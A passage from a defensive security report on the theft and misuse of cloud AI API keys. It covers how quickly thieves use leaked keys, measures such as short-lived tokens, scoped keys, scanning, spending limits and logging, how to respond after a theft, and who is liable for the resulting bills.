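Revoking a stolen key protects a customer sooner than a lawsuit can, as it did when Microsoft replaced the stolen Azure keys. A customer can revoke a key within minutes if it notices the theft, knows which key has leaked and can manage without that key.

### How quickly thieves act

Strangers were trying Permiso's exposed key within minutes. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) measured the time from theft to first use. The researcher put credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in files on decoy web servers. The credentials gave no access, and any attempt to use them set off an alarm. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and began trying them on Bedrock, Amazon's AI model service, within ten seconds. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took another set and tried it ten seconds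 later.

Both machines behaved alike and may have belonged to one operator, so ten seconds is not an average for all thieves. The experiment also doesn't show how long a file is exposed before somebody finds it. But it does show that replacing keys every night is not enough, because a thief who reads a key at nine in the morning has most of a day to use it.

A theft that the security company Fortinet investigated shows what can happen next. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack*, covered the case on 4 September, and Red Sky Alliance republished Fortinet's account. The intruder started with a leaked permanent AWS key that carried full administrator rights, and then:

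- created a new user in the victim's account
- subscribed to one or more AI models through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software store
- sent requests to those models, with the charges going to the victim.

AWS had no technical reason to refuse any of this, because the key had permission for all of it.

### Replace permanent keys with access tokens

An access token is a better choice than an API key wherever the software allows it. The program proves its identity to the cloud service, for example by running on a server that belongs to the account, and receives a token that expires automatically, so nobody has to write a lasting secret into the code.

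AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* recommends temporary credentials first, then short-term Bedrock keys, which last 12 hours at most. It reserves long-term keys for cases where neither works, such as packaged software that accepts only a fixed key. Microsoft recommends Entra ID, its identity service, for production systems.

Expiry limits losses but does not prevent them. The credentials in hrbrmstr's experiment were temporary too, and a thief who steals a new 12-hour key has up to 12 hours to spend the victim's money. A short-term key also has all the permissions of the identity that created it, which may cover much more than AI models.

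An organization can check this step by listing the long-term keys that still work and asking who needs each one. Some may effectively never expire. A sample log record in the AWS guide shows a key valid for 36,500 days, until 2125. Organizations can limit the lifetime of new long-term Bedrock keys or block their creation.

### Give each remaining key one purpose

Each remaining key should serve one application and reach only the models and regions that application needs. This means more keys to manage, but the owner can revoke one without stopping other applications. During a theft, people hesitate to revoke a key that several applications share.

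AWS gives keys created through Bedrock's web console a standard set of permissions, which covers model use and some actions in AWS Marketplace and on cloud servers. It advises customers to replace these permissions with a narrower set if their application doesn't need all of them.

A secrets manager is a service that supplies the key to a running program, so the key stays out of code and unencrypted files. The key is still exposed if the program prints it in a log or on a web page.

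A key can also gain access to more services after someone creates it. For years Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were not secrets and could go in a web page's public code. Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that if somebody later switched on Gemini, Google's AI model, in the same project, any unrestricted old key also worked for Gemini, and Google sent no warning.

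Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this access. Their owners included financial institutions, security companies and Google. Customers can check for the problem by looking in each Google Cloud project for the "Generative Language API", Gemini's name there, and then for keys that are unrestricted or specifically allow that service.

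### Scan for exposed keys

Secret scanning finds some of the keys that leak despite the earlier precautions. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Truffle Security found more than 9,000 working AWS key pairs that were publicly accessible. Truffle Security makes scanning software, but its commercial interest matters less here than it would in an estimate of losses, because whether a key works is a matter of fact.

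Scanning code for keys before a programmer publishes it can prevent a leak, while a later scan only shortens the exposure and may come too late, because thieves find leaked keys within minutes. Organizations still need the later scan because people bypass the first one, and because keys also leak through websites and the systems that build software.

Defenders can check for exposed keys in the places thieves search. In hrbrmstr's experiment, thieves asked web servers for the settings files of AI coding tools such as Cursor and Aider, and for OpenAI and Anthropic credential files. They also posed as the web crawlers of well-known AI companies. A site that trusts a visitor's stated name would let them in, but checking the visitor's network address exposes the disguise.

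When a scan finds a working key, the owner has to revoke it. If the owner only deletes it from the file, the key remains in older versions of the code, and a thief may already have a copy.

An organization can also plant its own decoy keys. No legitimate program uses them, so any attempt to use one is strong evidence of theft. hrbrmstr made the decoys harmless with just one set of rules that denied every action. Decoys won't reveal a thief who finds only the real key.

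### Set limits that stop spending

An alert may not be enough, as the case involving eight hours and a bill of nearly $1 million shows. If the whole bill built up in that time, the victim was losing about $125,000 an hour. At that rate, a theft that started at midnight would have caused a loss of about $125,000 when an alert went out at 1 a.m. If nobody read the alert until 8 a.m., the loss would have reached about $1 million.

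An alert based on billing data might not go out by then, because AWS typically updates its budget information every 8 to 12 hours. At $125,000 an hour, a theft that began just after one update could cost $1 million to $1.5 million before the next.

Alerts work better against slower thefts. METR would have saved about $570,000 if an alert had led it to revoke its stolen key after one day instead of three weeks.

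AWS offers several controls that sound alike but do different things:

| AWS control | Works without setup? | Effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service quotas | Yes | Reject requests above a limit per minute, but do not cap the monthly total | None |
| Cost Anomaly Detection | Yes | Sends alerts about unusual spending | Hours to a day |
| Budgets | No | Send alerts, and can trigger an action that the customer has prepared | Hours |
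| Permission rules | No | Block chosen models, regions or actions, whatever they cost | None |

KodeKloud, a company that trains cloud engineers, reported the delays. On 19 August, AWS (2026) extended Cost Anomaly Detection to other companies' models on Bedrock, including Claude. Before then, this automatic check did not cover some of the models that thieves most wanted.

A budget caps spending only if the customer adds a step that blocks further use. *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs*, a guide on Amazon's support forum, AWS re:Post, says, "Alerts alone do not stop spend." Another guide there, *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock*, says AWS has no built-in cap for individual users and describes two ways to build one. One relies on billing records, costs about $3.50 a month to run and lags by about an hour. The other reads logs of model use, costs about $15.50 a month and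 works almost in real time. The faster version is worth the extra $12 a month because an hour's lag could cost $125,000.

AWS also offers a free tool for new customers that can stop or delete resources when costs reach a threshold. Requests made with a stolen key don't depend on a server in the victim's account, so a customer should check that the tool's action blocks model use.

Since 17 August 2026, AWS has offered a new type of sign-up with spend limits. AWS can suspend or permanently close an account that exceeds them, according to a machine-generated summary of the terms from ConductAtlas (2026). The main argument against any hard cap is that it stops the owner's work along with the thief's. A separate account for experiments can have a strict cap, while a service that customers depend on may need a higher one and someone on call.

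Quotas deserve more attention because they take effect immediately. A customer can start from the loss it could bear overnight and calculate which quota to request. At the 2024 price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, $1,000 buys 62.5 million tokens, or about 87,000 a minute over 12 hours. Amazon's initial quota at the time was 500,000 tokens a minute in each region. The calculation holds only if the customer blocks the regions and models it doesn't use. If the quota is too low, requests will be rejected at busy times.

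Even a working quota allows some theft. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. The intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service began limiting them. If every request had succeeded and cost as much as a call in Permiso's experiment, the total would have been a little over $9,000.

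A setting called a "budget" or "limit" at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft may not stop requests when spending reaches it. Customers can test this by setting a very low one on a test project and sending requests for a day, because billing data can lag. If the requests still succeed and only an email arrives, the setting is an alert.

### Log model use and watch for signs of theft

AWS's CloudTrail service records actions such as creating a user or calling a model. A separate Bedrock log records the prompts and answers, but it is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Fortinet recommends turning on both.

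The Bedrock log shows what a thief did, but it also contains the customer's confidential prompts, so it needs protection. Red Canary's *Cloud service hijacking* adds that thieves' explicit prompts may disturb the people who read the logs. Bedrock can send this log only to storage in the same account and region. An intruder with administrator rights might delete it there, so the customer should keep a second copy elsewhere.

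Logging differs between cloud providers. Red Canary recommends placing a gateway in front of Azure's AI service because visibility is otherwise very limited. Google Cloud records administrative activity on Vertex AI, its model platform, and customers can turn on more detailed logging.

Most signs of theft also have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | What a thief may be doing | Innocent explanation |
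|---|---|---|
| Requests for lists of models in many regions | Finding out what the key can reach | New inventory software |
| Tiny test requests, or a run of permission errors | Testing the key | A developer setting up a program |
| Unfamiliar models or regions | Using whatever the account can reach | Staff trying a new model |
| Sudden volume, or heavy use at night | Reselling the access | A new product or a scheduled job |
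| A new user who soon subscribes to a model | Creating a second way in | A new project |
| Someone checking, deleting or redirecting the logs | Avoiding detection | Maintenance |

The early signs matter most because they appear before the large charges. According to research by the security company Datadog, summarized in O RLY CYBER (2026), thieves test AWS keys by confirming that the key works, listing the available models across regions, and sending test prompts capped at four tokens. Some tools also look up the account's credit balance. Sysdig noticed that intruders were interested in logging, and Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026) provides a ready-made rule that detects when someone deletes or redirects Bedrock's log.

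Fortinet advises against treating an account's first use of Bedrock as an incident unless there is a second sign, such as a new user or an unfamiliar network address. This advice suits a company where many teams are trying AI. A company that has approved no AI use can investigate the first request or, better, block the service in advance.

Detection can fail without anyone noticing, so it needs testing. A colleague can send a harmless request from a region the company never uses, and the security team can time how long it takes someone to ask about it.

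### What to do after a theft

**The customer should revoke access first.** Leaving the key active so investigators can watch the intruder costs about $2,000 a minute at a rate of $125,000 an hour. For long-term Bedrock keys, AWS describes deactivating the key immediately and deleting it after assessing the incident. For a short-term key, the customer should end the session behind it or block the associated identity from using such keys, rather than wait for the key to expire.

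After revoking a leaked key, the victim has to find every user, key, session and model subscription that appeared after the first misuse, in all regions. In the Fortinet case, revoking the key might not have stopped the theft, because the intruder had created a new user. Fortinet says intruders in such attacks typically also create a Bedrock key for the new user.

The search should also cover services other than AI. In hrbrmstr's experiment, another operator tested whether stolen credentials could be used to send email and text messages. In the CrowdStrike case, the intruder could not use the account's AI models at first, so they obtained temporary credentials and greater permissions. A thief may therefore be able to reach more than the key allowed when it leaked.

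If requests continue after the key is revoked, the intruder still has a way in. These requests will appear in the logs sooner than on the bill, which may keep rising for hours as charges for earlier use are added.

A company whose key was stolen should keep its logs and dispute the bill. Useful evidence includes the time of the first misuse, the network addresses, the models used that the company had never used itself, and when it noticed the theft and revoked the key. The company should also keep any warning from the provider, even one it missed. It should contact the provider's billing and security teams before the payment date, because after an automatic payment it may have to request a refund instead of disputing the charge.

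### Who is responsible for the loss

Providers mainly argue that only customers can control who holds their keys. The customer agreement that Microsoft quotes in its complaint against Storm-2139 requires customers to control their users' access and makes them "responsible for any use of the Products that does not comply with this Agreement". The Fortinet case supports this view, since Amazon neither leaked that permanent key nor gave it administrator rights.

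But the complaint also supports criticism of Microsoft. In it, Microsoft calls key authentication the default for most Azure services, while advising customers to use another method in production. If keys are too risky for production, Microsoft could make the safer method the default. One warning quoted in the complaint concerns "unauthorized use of your search service", so it was apparently written for a different product, and an Azure OpenAI customer may never have seen it.

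Providers can monitor for abnormal use. Microsoft says that its abuse monitoring examines usage patterns and that employees may review flagged prompts. However, the examples in the complaint concern how often and how severely harmful content appears, rather than cost, so a thief writing ordinary software might not stand out. A provider may also notice a stolen key without promptly stopping its use, as Amazon's six-week delay in Permiso's experiment shows.

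The case for blaming the provider is strongest for the old Google keys. Their owners followed Google's instructions, and the keys became dangerous because of how Google designed access to Gemini. When Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, Google replied that the behavior was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after Leon and colleagues showed that one of Google's own public keys had the same access.

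Amazon's decision to introduce long-term Bedrock keys is harder to judge. Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* called it unexpected, because long-lived credentials constantly cause security incidents. But such a key works only with Bedrock, so it is less dangerous than the administrator key in the Fortinet case.

A fair division of losses would depend on who could have prevented each one. A customer that publishes an administrator key bears much of the blame for the break-in. But it has less control over the size of the bill if the provider's cost data are up to 12 hours old, while the provider can count requests as they arrive.

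Google has since changed its defaults. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Google began blocking dormant keys on 7 May and now requires at least one restriction on new keys created in its cloud console. On 19 June, seven months after the first report, Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys. Google also planned to stop accepting standard keys for Gemini by September, in favor of "auth keys" that work only with Gemini by default.

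These changes do nothing about bills that customers have already received. Truffle Security heard from a small business owner in Canada with a $10,000 bill and a developer who reported a $1 million bill. It also cites another developer's report of $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. It does not say whether Google reduced any of these bills.

A Microsoft customer in that position could cite the complaint, which refers to the value of services the defendants "fraudulently obtained from Microsoft". That wording implies that the thieves stole from Microsoft, which makes it awkward to charge the customer for the same use. But the agreement's clause about "any use" supports the charge, so the customer may not get a refund.
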